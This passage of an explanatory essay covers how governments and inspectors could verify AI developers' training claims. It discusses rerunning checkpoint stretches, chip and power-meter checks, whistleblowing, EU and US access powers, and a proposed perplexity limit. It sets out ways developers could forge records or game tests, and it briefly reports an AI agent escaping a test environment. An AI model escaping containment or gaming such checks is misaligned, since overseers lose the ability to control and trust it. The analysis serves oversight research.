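Finding the right chip is not enough if the developer can forge a training record that leads to the weights on it. The developer might forge only part of the record. Suppose the record has 10,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer has changed 5 per cent of them, perhaps to hide some of the training text. Rerunning 59 stretches chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one changed stretch. For V3, this would take about 16,000 chip-hours, or $31,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

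This calculation assumes that rerunning a forged stretch always exposes the forgery, which nobody has shown. Shavit built on an existing method called proof-of-learning, and other researchers had already found ways to defeat its original version. His problem is harder because the forger knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the run itself. He leaves the search for a secure method to future research.

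He does suggest some ways to make forgery harder. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Developers could also be required to start every run from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. Otherwise a developer could present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. Developers already generate their starting weights in much this way, which is how Will DePue's team could match DeepSeek's models to particular kinds of chip.

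The developer could also register a hash of its training text and settings before the run. It would not yet know what the weights will be when a chip takes a snapshot, so it could not prepare a false record that ends at the right values. This is less useful for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the program rewards its successes, because the model produces much of the data during that stage.

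The system also has running costs, because chips stand idle during snapshots and the developer has to store every checkpoint until an inspector has seen it. One checkpoint of V3 would need at least 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Shavit expects the costs to grow in proportion to the compute a developer uses, and notes that companies would accept an extra 1 per cent much more readily than 20 per cent.

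### Six ways to check the same rule

Shavit's plan depends heavily on the software inside the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to avoid relying on any one method. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six separate "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance with a rule on its own.

Under these proposals, inspectors need to confirm that a developer really did the work it declares, and that it did no large-scale work that it failed to declare. The second part covers both undeclared work at known data centres and hidden data centres that nobody has reported.

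| Layer | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | what each chip ran | some features are common, but checking a chip's work is unsolved | chips may need replacing, and their maker may not be trustworthy |
| Taps on the network between chips | whether the data they exchange fits the declared work | some versions could go onto existing chips, but need development | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
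| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | whether declared work explains all the computing | could go onto existing chips, but needs development | inspectors need trusted computers for the reruns |
| Whistleblower programmes | anything that staff know | could start soon | depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | contradictions between accounts | simple, with precedents | people may lie successfully |
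| National intelligence | hidden sites and secret runs | already in use | other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Add-on devices are attractive because replacing chips is expensive. Replacing 100,000 chips would cost $2 billion at $20,000 each, the price implied by Amodei's estimate for DeepSeek's stock of chips.

A network tap records the data that passes between chips during a run. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, so the traffic should be consistent with the model and text that the developer declared. Inspectors cannot yet reliably confirm from this traffic that the chips did only the declared work.

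Inspectors would use power meters to compare the electricity a building used with the amount its declared work should have needed, then rerun samples of that work to check that it was real. A company could still hide computing within the comparison's margin of error. A building with 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation. If inspectors could account for its computing only to within 10 per cent, the company could hide a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the size of V3's.

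Whistleblowing requires no new technology. If 50 people know about a secret run and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 64 per cent. This estimate is probably too high for a government project, because the organisers would pick people they trusted and could punish anyone who talked.

All these methods test whether a developer followed a technical rule. As Baker and colleagues point out, someone still has to show that the rule reduces the danger. For example, proof that a model used less than 10^26 FLOP would not show that it was harmless.

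### Secrecy, hidden chips and readiness

Companies have good reason to keep training records from inspectors, because the records contain the weights and methods their business depends on, and an inspector could leak them or work for a rival country. Shavit proposes using a small group of computers that both sides trust, disconnected from the outside world. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of its record. It later loads the record onto these computers, which check it against the hashes, rerun the selected stretches of training and report only whether they passed, so the inspectors never see the text or the weights.

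This shifts the problem to building computers that rivals such as the United States and China would both trust, which Baker and colleagues list among the work still to do.

When people inspect a developer's work, secrecy can keep much of the evidence from the public. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers advance faster.

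METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps in the evidence are. They still have to trust METR's judgement of what it saw, as members of Congress had to trust the CIA in 1959. But METR does not compete with Anthropic, and anyone who distrusts it could ask a second organisation to look at the same material.

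In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to place evaluators from several outside organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor its published figures. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require such access. Evaluators who work in the company for months could notice an undeclared run much more easily than visitors who see only what the staff prepare for them, but they may also come to depend on the company's goodwill.

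Another objection is that none of these checks work on chips that inspectors do not know about. The register would have to be accurate from the start, but companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and many of those chips lacked the necessary security features. Trade figures for servers going from Taiwan to China conflict, so governments would probably struggle to find all the chips now.

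Shavit replies that new chips, at least, are easy to count. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors could watch production there and record each chip's owner from then on. Chips made earlier would matter less as they became outdated.

Very large runs are also hard to hide. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 37,000 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation, and they would draw about 53 megawatts. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only a tenth of that power, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. The checks are therefore most reliable for the largest runs, and the more unregistered chips there are, the larger a run must be before inspectors can expect to find it.

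The hardware also isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip-based checks and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Nvidia used a similar lock, based on signed software, to slow cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. In March 2021 it accidentally released a driver that removed the restriction from one model. A government that relied on such a lock to enforce a treaty would have to plan for similar mistakes as well as deliberate attacks.

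Developers can already publish hashes of their training records, as Shavit suggests. If DeepSeek had done this for V3 in December 2024, it could later have shown the record to a neutral inspector, who could have used the hashes to confirm that DeepSeek had not rewritten it after people began to doubt the cost. The inspector could not have used them to tell whether the record was accurate in the first place, or whether DeepSeek had made other runs.

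### What governments can demand now

No current law requires snapshots or sealed training records, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. These must include the training compute, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy use. The Commission can therefore do the consistency check that outsiders did for V3, with more figures and with penalties for false ones.

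Officials can evaluate the model themselves if the documents are not enough or if they are investigating a systemic risk. They can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for deeper technical access, including to the source code, and can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

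These powers are strongest for models on the European market. The Act exempts models that a developer makes only for scientific research, and it also exempts research and testing before a model's release. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power over a company's internal testing. Outsiders may most want to examine an unreleased model, which a developer could use internally for months.

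The American arrangement is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued in October that this is in practice a licensing system.

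The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train its models on published test questions, and some tests involve dangerous methods of attack. But officials could publish the rules for access and the criteria for approval without revealing the tests. Until they do, a customer who hears that the government has examined a model cannot tell whether officials tested it thoroughly or only had the opportunity to test it.

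### Perplexity as a limit

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To apply such limits, developers would need a quantity to measure. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that the rules need to be shared because a cautious company would otherwise fall behind. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result.

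As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which comes directly from the pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, which is a perplexity of about 2.1. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7.

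Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, since the proposal does at least say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

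A limit on perplexity would catch much of the improvement from better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss because a developer could build a stronger model with the same compute. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz makes this point but is not sure that perplexity is the right measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic also considers loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

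Kaplan objects to perplexity as the basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o on an index of ability to reinforcement learning, since the two models had almost the same loss. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit would encourage this, although reinforcement learning has its own safety problems.

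The measure would also be easy to game. Developers want their models to score well on most tests, but a company near a perplexity limit would want its model to predict text badly, which is much easier to arrange. For example, it could add a small program that takes 5 per cent of the probability from the model's predictions and spreads it over every possible token. This would raise the measured loss by about 0.05, as much as OpenAI's loss had recently been falling in four months. The company could restore the full model after the test by removing the program. It could also leave computer code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later, or end "pretraining" early and give the remaining work another name.

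The choice of text matters for the same reason. There are at least three options:

- OpenAI's private code is what Pachocki used for the published figures. Competitors cannot run the test themselves, and would hardly send their unreleased models to OpenAI.
- With a public collection, anyone could repeat the measurement on an open-weight model. But developers could train on the same text, or deliberately leave out anything like it.
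- A neutral body could collect new text for each test, written after the model's training ended. Some samples would be harder to predict than others, so the testers would need to run the same older model, such as DeepSeek's V3, on every sample for comparison.

The testers would also have to agree on a unit for averaging the loss. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 different tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Testers could compare such models by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, as long as everyone used the same text.

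Developers could measure their own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done so far, but then a limit would depend on what the companies it was supposed to restrain reported about themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. Competitors would be motivated to look for cheating, but they could also learn a lot from a rival's unreleased model, and they might all prefer a generous limit.

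A government institute or another neutral body would be a better choice. It would use the kind of isolated computers that Shavit describes. The developer would bring its weights, the testers would bring their secret text, and neither would see what the other brought. The testers would have to run the weights with their own software so that the developer could not add noise to the predictions. They would also need to train the model a little further to see whether its loss dropped suspiciously fast.

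Inspectors would still not know whether the developer had brought its best model. It could bring last year's model, which would pass easily. To rule this out, inspectors would have to know what else the developer had trained, which would require the chip register, the snapshots and the random inspections.
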